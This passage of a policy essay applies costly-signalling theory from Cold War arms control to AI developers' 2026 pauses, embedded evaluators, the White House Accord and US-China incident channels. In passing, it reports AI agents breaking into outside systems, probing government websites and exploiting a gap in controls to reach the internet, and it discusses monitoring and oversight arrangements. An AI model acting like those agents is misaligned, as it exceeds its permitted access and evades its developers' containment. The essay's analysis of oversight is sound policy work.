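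Kydd, by contrast, treats the concessions as costly signals that an expansionist Soviet Union would not have sent. The best support for this view is which forces Moscow chose to give up. Decline explains why it would cut spending, but a hostile government could have found savings elsewhere. The intermediate-range missiles were already built and cheap to keep, and destroying them under inspection saved very little. The tank divisions and river-crossing units in Eastern Europe were what an invasion of the West would have needed first. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had also faced a stagnating economy without offering anything comparable, although Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that the burden was still growing and that leaders were slow to recognise it.

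The two explanations are partly compatible. Decline probably made Gorbachev willing to make concessions for better relations, and the West could learn something about his aims from what he chose to give up. But the Soviet Union might still have recovered and become aggressive again. Yoder argues that a state's cooperation while others constrain it may not indicate how it will act once it is strong. Some American officials feared that Gorbachev was trying to gain time to rebuild. Withdrawing from Eastern Europe was persuasive partly because even a stronger Soviet Union could not easily have undone it.

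### What experiments show about senders and receivers

Historical cases can't settle whether a costly act persuades because of its cost, since receivers learn many other things at the same time. Quek therefore ran three controlled experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) and described in detail in Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013). In two of them, a sender threatened to fight over a prize and a receiver chose whether to confront the sender or stay out. Half of the senders would fight and half were bluffing. A sender could add a cost of 2 points to its threat, in a game where the highest payoff was 10. Quek set the payoffs so that a bluffer always did worse by adding the cost, getting at most 1 point with a costly threat and at least 2 with a free one. A receiver who worked this out would know that only a sender who would fight had reason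 to add the cost.

Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the online version, with 339 American participants, 30 per cent of resolved senders paid the cost, compared with 11 per cent of bluffers. Among 64 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who played three rounds, the figures were 49 and 10 per cent.

Receivers responded much less. Online, 55 per cent stayed out after a costly threat and 51 per cent after a free one. In the laboratory the figures were 71 and 56 per cent, but with only 96 decisions that gap could be due to chance. When Quek asked receivers afterwards how likely it was that the sender would really fight, the laboratory students rated costly threats more credible, at 3.82 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 2.71 for free ones. A moderate effect on their choices therefore remains possible. The online receivers rated the two kinds almost equally, at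 3.05 and 3.01. Given how Quek matched the players, three-quarters of the costly threats they saw came from senders that would fight, so confronting one earned 4 points on average, against 6 for staying out. Even so, 45 per cent confronted.

In the third experiment, American adults read about a country that had mobilised its army and threatened war over territory. Those told that the mobilisation was very costly rated the threat 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those told that it was not very costly rated it 5.23. In a larger version with 425 people, the cost of mobilising again made no significant difference, but the cost of the war itself did. People seem to have considered whether carrying out the threat would be worthwhile rather than how much the country had already spent. A receiver who judged an AI pause the same way would care less about how much revenue the developer had lost than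 about whether pausing was still in the developer's interest.

Quek later tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
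| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs made threats more believable in this test. Small sunk, tied-hands or installment costs had no effect, and Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may itself show a lack of resolve. This raises doubts about GRIT, which begins with small gestures. However, a low reducible cost raised the average rating by almost a full point.

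The table gives less reason to prefer reducible costs than that result suggests. At the high level they scored 4.95, almost the same as tied hands at 4.91, and at the low level they scored slightly less than tied hands. They rose more steeply because they started lower. The four versions without any cost described logically the same situation, a threat with nothing at stake, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. This difference in wording had a larger effect than raising the cost from nothing to the maximum did for three of the four kinds of signal. The wording of an official statement of restraint might therefore matter too.

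These experiments all concerned threats, and research on conciliatory acts is less encouraging. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of the American public and found a negativity bias. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but doubted that even a large troop withdrawal was a sincere conciliatory gesture. If officials share this bias, one new export control or one rushed model release could undo the effect of several pauses.

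Receivers also differ in what they want to believe. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun studied how Americans interpret costly reassurance, using two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so the signals drove opinions further apart. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that fits their outlook and look for faults in evidence that does not. It fits the reception of Gorbachev well, although Scowcroft and Cheney also had respectable reasons for doubt. Motivated reasoning is a serious problem for the theory, which predicts that everyone who sees the same informative signal will move in the same direction.

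Consulting advisers may not help much. Kertzer reports a large experiment in which groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when new information arrived. Results from members of the public may not hold for statesmen, but Quek cites an earlier study in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as ordinary citizens did.

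Some experiments outside international relations give the theory more support, at least on the sender's side. Lang (2023) had 1,440 Americans play games in which groups competed and members could contribute to a common pool, and found that costly signals distinguished the more cooperative players. LEVYNA, a Czech research laboratory, reports three studies with over 2,200 participants in which costly signals separated cooperators from selfish players more clearly under time pressure. But Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that people trusted promises more often when they had taken more effort to make, even though their senders were no more trustworthy. Together with Quek's games, this suggests that receivers sometimes ignore informative costs and sometimes reward uninformative ones.

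### The Biological Weapons Convention

A state can also exploit a receiver's inability to check its signals. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it along with the United States and Britain on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian network of institutes and factories that helped it build the largest biological weapons programme in history. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

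In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

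The Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by signing the convention, because no inspector would check whether it complied. An exploiter stood to gain from signing, since the other parties would disarm. By the separating condition, the signature was therefore no evidence of good intentions. American officials had accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear ones. In terms of the trust threshold, they believed that *l*, the loss from holding back while a rival cheats, was small, so they needed little trust. That judgment may have been reasonable for the weapons of 1972, but it took less account of what two decades of secret research might produce.

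The United States had meanwhile sent a sincere signal. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and the military then destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, who was second in command of Biopreparat before he emigrated in 1992, later wrote that Soviet specialists had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. Because neither side could see inside the other's laboratories, the American renunciation failed to reassure the Soviets and the Soviet deception went undetected.

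It is less certain why the Soviet Union cheated. Some officials may have wanted an advantage, others may sincerely have feared a hidden American programme, and ambitious scientists saw military money as a way to catch up in molecular biology. These motives point to different types of sender, though they led to the same violation. The Soviet programme continued while Gorbachev was destroying missiles and withdrawing tanks, and Kremlin papers show that aides had told him about it by 1990 at the latest. Anyone who inferred from the missile treaty that Moscow was now generally keeping its arms control promises would have been wrong. This fits Yoder's point that restraint on one issue may reveal little about another.

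### What carries over to AI

The gestures that worked best concerned things that outsiders could count or detect. Satellites could photograph tank parks and missile bases, and air samples would reveal a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Biological weapons research was harder to detect because it took place indoors, with equipment that could also make vaccines. Much work on AI is also hard to check, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. Unless inspectors are admitted, a promise to halt a training run is therefore hard to verify, like a state's promise under the Biological Weapons Convention not to develop such weapons.

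The negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced a similar limitation and left out what they could not reliably monitor. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would require, so the treaty permitted those tests. The two superpowers then moved their testing underground and continued it for more than 25 years. AI rivals who restrict only visible activities, such as public releases, should likewise expect some of the effort to shift to internal use.

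The dispute over Gorbachev also suggests how to assess a developer that may have paused because it had no choice. Technical trouble or a shortage of compute could explain why OpenAI halted its training run in August 2026, but not why it would let independent assessors confirm that the run had not continued under another name. A receiver can learn most from the parts of an act that the sender's difficulties would not have forced on it, just as the tank divisions were more informative than the cuts in spending.

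Gestures in AI also have less time to build trust. More than four years passed between Gorbachev's test suspension and the fall of the communist governments in Eastern Europe, and many in Washington remained unconvinced for most of that time. Missiles and tanks changed slowly enough that a concession made in 1987 still mattered in 1989. OpenAI was rolling out a new model within weeks of announcing its pause, before a cautious government would have decided what the pause meant.

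## Do delays and outside evaluators show that an AI company will hold back?

AI companies were delaying models and publicising the delays well before 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, and later explained that it had not wanted to speed up the race. CSET's brief examined both cases as possible signals of restraint and found Anthropic's more convincing. OpenAI's care over GPT-4 made little impression on competitors because the company had released ChatGPT in the meantime, and they were rushing to match it. Anthropic, by waiting, lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic probably expected to lose less than it now seems to have lost. Outsiders also had only the company's word for what the unreleased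 model could do, and Futurism, a technology news site, later accused Amodei of mythologising the decision.

### The appeals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about who should slow AI down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. In July both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and they paused some of their training.

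On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for "pacing", which means slowing the gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The essay gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face had involved a swarm of agents that a more capable version could turn into a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. It proposed three steps:

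1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

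Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. Two days later, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. He also said that it now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run will be safe, before any reinforcement learning run likely to raise capabilities a lot.

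Most of this was non-binding talk, and Google's later conduct shows how little an endorsement commits a company to. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. This broke no promise, because Hassabis had not named any limit that Google would observe. David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a better test on the evening the essay came out. According to Berkowitz, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, everyone would know they only wanted rules that suited them.

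### What the pauses cost

Both companies had already slowed down somewhat by then, and OpenAI soon slowed down further. The table applies the same test to three pauses and to OpenAI's decision to postpone selling shares to the public.

| Act | What the company gave up | Why an exploiter might do the same | Who outside could confirm it | How the company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and progress on its largest planned run | To repair its security, or to free scarce compute | Nobody | At will |
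| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of its riskier reinforcement learning, and some hacking tests | To prevent more break-ins by its models | Outside testers, but only for the tests they ran | At will, and mostly before the announcement |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | To head off legislation | Nobody | Once it judged its own repairs sufficient |
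| OpenAI's postponed share sale | Money from public investors in 2026 | To avoid selling at a bad moment | Anyone | By listing in 2027 |

In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run but continued with smaller ones, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. It is unclear when the slowdown began. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July. OpenAI may also have been short of compute. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of the new Astra model had led the company to stop accepting subscribers to its $200 plan. A developer that needs its chips for paying customers loses less by postponing a training run, whatever its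 intentions.

Anthropic did not disclose its summer pause until 1 September. By the time Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. A company that pauses purely for effect would want people to know while the pause lasts, so the silence counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. But the silence also meant that no rival could respond to the pause and nobody could check it.

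OpenAI's September pause is the most informative of the three. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the live internet, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. Any developer would have stopped that run. But IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that OpenAI also stopped all other training of its most capable models, stopped evaluating them, and stopped letting them use tools. It also abandoned the model involved, although training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The fault did not require OpenAI to widen the pause or abandon the model, and a developer that cared only about speed would have done neither.

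Political pressure is the main reason to doubt that the pause shows restraint. According to Condon, it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and members of Congress were already demanding action. An exploiter might well give up a few weeks of training to avoid a law that would slow it for years. The pause did not stop sales either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a halt to the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, but Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for putting a model with a "critical" hacking rating online the next day. Whichever account is right, a company can halt training and still earn money from finished models.

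OpenAI also planned to spend about a fifth of the compute that runs its models on monitoring them, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI отложила выход на IPO из-за вопросов безопасности* (2026). If an automated system raises an alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, or the model stops. Monitoring is a heavy recurring expense, or installment cost, that an exploiter would be tempted to cut as soon as attention moved elsewhere. An outsider would have trouble noticing the cut, so the figure deserves less weight than its size suggests.

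### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented this and several other steps as a voluntary start on the laws it proposed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The company also held back general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

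How much a six-week delay matters depends on the competitor. Amodei called it "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. OpenAI therefore has more reason than Beijing to see the delay as a sacrifice.

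The delay also did not stop research. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. This affects the separating condition because an exploiter would put its best researchers on exactly that work. If better methods found in the meantime let the January run catch up by two weeks, the company loses only four weeks. But Profile also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of specialists to security projects and was moving more than 100 others. People rebuilding network defences are not improving the next model, so these transfers may reveal more than the date does.

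Even a complete six-week stop would have to be judged against Anthropic's overall speed. Weeks earlier, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses AI systems, had estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace.

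The sharpest criticism of the delay came from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches. It pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough. The company had also listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest stock-market debut on record, and released new models ten days earlier. The post argued that Anthropic was advertising its caution to new shareholders while delaying nothing that earned money.

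The timing weakens part of this charge. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for the share sale. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress compared with competitors. A company that wanted only to attract buyers would not have disclosed the delay there. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law provided a little of the verification that the announcement lacked. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale, and while it stays private it doesn't have to make such disclosures, which removes one way to check its claims.

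The prospectus also gave a narrower reason for the delay than the essay did. It cited only protecting the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, from theft, while the essay also cited alignment, the work of getting models to act as their developers intend. Racing developers also want to protect their weights, so only the part of the delay that Anthropic spends on alignment distinguishes it from them, and outsiders cannot tell how large that part is.

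Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. An exploiter could profit from a delay if investors reward caution that much, but the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches notes, and the price had been rebounding from a fall the week before. The rise does suggest that investors did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss.

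The second essay also described a smaller experiment, in which Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training it. Safety research may go ahead during that time. According to Freedom Bunker, AI writes over 80 per cent of the company's new code, so two weeks without the best model is a real inconvenience. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, doing a little alone and more if others must join in, but so would a company that hoped to see its rivals restricted.

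### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could settle much of this question. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

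The evaluators do not get access to customer data, exchanges with lawyers, or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes are high enough. METR has separated the team from its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains.

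| Level | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge | None named |
| Third | Employee-like | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

These rights go well beyond what evaluators had before. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as informal trials. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's risks, METR relied on documents the company chose to share, written answers and interviews. In early 2026, METR assessed a report that relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. The right to dispute a redaction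 publicly is therefore new, and it lets outside readers at least learn when the company is withholding something METR considers important.

The weak point of the arrangement is that Anthropic picks its evaluators and could presumably end their access or decline to renew it, since that access rests on a private agreement and not on law. Evaluators have some protection because a sudden expulsion would be conspicuous, but a gradual narrowing of what they can see would be harder to notice. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

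Critics doubt that the arrangement lives up to the original promise. The newsletter thezvi praised the commitment but wrote that it had not fully held up in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people who read internal reports all day will still miss a great deal, but they don't need to find everything to deter cheating. In the earlier example, an inspector who catches half of all breaches can deter it, provided that exposure harms the company enough.

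METR has already shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff interviews, from which METR estimated that the company was developing AI twice as fast as before. It published this estimate even though it was awkward for Anthropic, which was urging everyone to slow down.

Admitting evaluators also meets the separating condition better than a delay does. Any developer that admits them risks leaks and loses some staff time, but a dishonest one also risks exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official in Beijing thinks 80 per cent of cooperators and 60 per cent of exploiters would delay a run by six weeks. Seeing a delay then raises the official's estimate that the developer is a cooperator from 0.4 to 0.47. If only 50 per cent of cooperators but just 15 per cent of exploiters would admit evaluators on METR's terms, seeing a developer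 do so is much stronger evidence and raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.69, above the threshold of 0.6.

Evaluators can also make other signals more credible. METR's team was inside Anthropic when the company postponed its pretraining run, and the September essay described verifying such commitments as a job for embedded evaluators. A one-line statement from METR that no such run had started before January would answer most of Tech Trenches' objection without revealing a trade secret. It would do less to reassure Chinese officials, who would have to trust an American non-profit whose client is the company it assesses. METR's security also matters, because an intruder in its systems might learn what its team had seen. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes no sensitive information leaked.

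OpenAI has been slower. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. A month later the company was still finalising contracts. By then it had also dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva carried as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, the dismissals have damaged OpenAI's evaluation scheme before it starts, whatever the reason for them, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them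 where to look.

### Employees who resign

Employees can send costly signals too. Days before the September essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned of the danger AI poses to humanity. People who resign give up pay and influence over the company's decisions, and someone who did not believe the warning would have little reason to accept those losses. People who sign a public letter, as staff at AI companies did in July, give up much less, particularly when colleagues sign too.

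A resignation is less clear evidence about the employer. It indicates that an insider did not trust the company to be careful enough, which should lower a rival's estimate of its restraint. It also removes someone who would have objected to the next risky decision. But resignations strengthen the case that fear of AI within these companies is genuine. An employee who leaves gains nothing from regulation that favours the former employer, so it is hard to explain why people quit over their fears if the alarm is a marketing strategy.

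Unlike hawkish voters, researchers who stay may also help to enforce a company's promises, because those who joined for its caution might leave if it broke its word. Amodei's second essay says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in copying the practice after a few candidates cited it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. If this is true, a company that abandons its caution would lose staff.

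Earlier in 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the new policy, concluded that the company would now do whatever it thought right, and that outsiders would have to decide how far to trust its judgment. Anthropic still raised $81 billion in a share sale later that year. Any loss of goodwill was too small to make the company keep its promise.

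Anthropic's later restraint partly offsets this. Tech Trenches notes that the company kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and Amodei has said that it probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. Anthropic gave up more revenue this way than through the six-week delay, but an exploiter could have used the unreleased model for its own research, so withholding it may not have slowed the company's progress. The Next Web describes the withheld model, the weakened pledge and the share sale as parts of a single paradox. They are easier to reconcile if Anthropic is willing to hold back when it judges the sacrifice bearable but unwilling to bind itself in advance. A rival who believed that would give more weight to Anthropic's current actions than to its policies for the future.

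### The White House Accord and OpenAI's statement

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior officers of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process.

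The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It also creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore comply by hiring a friendly auditor to run an easy test. Developers with very different attitudes to speed all signed, as one would expect in a pooling equilibrium, so the signatures do little to distinguish them. The accord may still be useful if it leads companies to expect one another to use outside evaluators, because a developer that refused would then stand out.

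The signing was also weak evidence of Washington's intentions. Trump gave up nothing by it, and at the same event he said the race would probably have no second place. A few days earlier, he had told reporters that the United States would not put on the brakes.

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed limits that rise as safety techniques improve. They also described the assurance problem, complaining that OpenAI had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. They said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

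They put no figure on that cost. The only new sacrifice in the statement was OpenAI's decision to publish a measure of model capability that it regards as commercially sensitive. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and that the proposal does not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a developer that broke them. Amodei would give government agencies or licensed testers the power to block a model. A developer that planned to ignore the limits would fear that more than an agreement among companies, so support for it is the better signal, if the company still supports it once Congress has a bill.

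### Self-interest, small steps and Beijing

Critics suspected that safety talk serves the large companies even before the pauses. In 2025 Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit one's own firm. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, repeated the accusation after the second essay. Le Pogam argued that rules for frontier developers would favour firms that can afford large legal teams, and that Amodei had not addressed who would restrain the regulators.

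Calls for regulation cannot settle the matter, because a sincere company and a self-serving one might both make them, but the details of what a company asks for are more helpful. A developer seeking protection would want a single weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded compliant firms from lawsuits. In passages of the second essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues instead that states should be free to go further and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Those positions would cost Anthropic money if Congress adopted them. Anthropic has also at least partly met Sacks's own challenge by admitting METR and delaying a run before any law required it. Proponents of the capture theory can still explain these steps as a way to win favourable rules later, but they have to assume that Anthropic is patient and willing to be embarrassed.

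Others complain that the companies do far too little. thezvi argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to set an example, and so encourages others to race as well. thezvi also asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. His answer would be cheap talk, but it would be useful because he has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and a rival needs to know which objection matters more. A company is in an assurance game if it would stop when everyone else did, but not if it values the benefits of AI too highly to stop.

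Beijing has a different reason to be unimpressed. Chinese state media called the September essay a plan for containment, and the essay's reasoning gave that charge some support. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. An American developer could accept a slowdown of that size even if it intended to stay ahead of China permanently. The slowdown therefore does little to help China tell cooperators from exploiters, however far it sets the developer back against other American firms. The second essay again paired its call for cooperation on safety with continued limits on chip exports.

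Amodei suggested agreements that would bind both the United States and China. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself, which Amodei compared to Cold War caps on missile numbers. No company can conclude such an agreement, and Altman has said that OpenAI will need its government's help with international coordination. Chinese officials who want to know whether American restraint would extend to them will therefore have to look at what the US government does.

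## Do incident channels and joint emergency responses show a will to cooperate?

The US government's main cooperative step towards China on AI in 2026 was to agree on an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of serious AI incidents. Opening a channel is usually the least demanding of four things rivals can do about an emergency.

| Act | What it costs the sender | Why an exploiter might do it too |
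|---|---|---|
| Opening a channel | A few staff and some criticism at home | It also wants to avoid an accidental war |
| Reporting an incident abroad | Clues to what it can detect, and how quickly | The warning may turn the receiver against a common enemy |
| Disclosing its own failure | Reputation, legal protection and a hint of what its systems can do | The other side knows already, or soon will |
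| Working jointly on the response | Technical details and a view of its defences | It sees the receiver's defences in return |

The second act is to report an incident for which the sender is not to blame. For instance, American agencies might notice that criminals are using a stolen model against Chinese banks and tell Beijing. The order of the acts is only approximate, because two governments that chase the same criminals together may give away less than one that admits to losing control of its own model.

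Suppose the official in Beijing still puts the probability that Washington is a cooperator at 0.4. If 95 per cent of cooperators and 90 per cent of exploiters would open a channel, opening one raises the estimate to 0.41. Admitting a failure can be far more informative, but only if the sender could have hidden it. If 40 per cent of cooperators and 10 per cent of exploiters would admit a failure that nobody else had noticed, doing so raises the estimate to 0.73. Once the victim has traced the attack, perhaps 90 per cent of cooperators and 80 per cent of exploiters would admit it, and the estimate rises only to 0.43.

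An incident channel may be worth having even if it reveals little about intentions, because hostile governments also lose if one mistakes a malfunction for an attack and retaliates. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned of such a misreading before the May summit, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, including a way to communicate about incidents.

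### Why governments and companies hide incidents

If an American model broke into a foreign power grid during a test, warning Beijing would also reveal that the model can break into power grids. A government that reports someone else's incident may reveal where it gathers intelligence. In the first hours of an incident, officials often know so little that they would later have to withdraw anything they said.

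Governments can be strongly tempted to conceal an accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days, and made a short announcement only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident within days, but an AI incident may be easier to hide. The victim of an AI intrusion may notice it without knowing whose model was responsible, or that a model was involved at all.

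Companies have to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, said that OpenAI's management was responsible for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, Bessent added that the laboratories could slow down at any time. Holding managers responsible gives them a reason to prevent such incidents, but also to keep quiet about any they fail to prevent. American aviation regulators address this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report their inadvertent mistakes to a confidential system.

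Honest reporting can also make careful developers look bad. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that hardly looks, so a country that reports few incidents may have safe models, poor monitoring or a habit of concealment. A large number of reports isn't necessarily a good sign either, because an exploiter could send false alarms to make its rival shut systems down or to see how the rival reacts.

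### How the Cold War lines became useful

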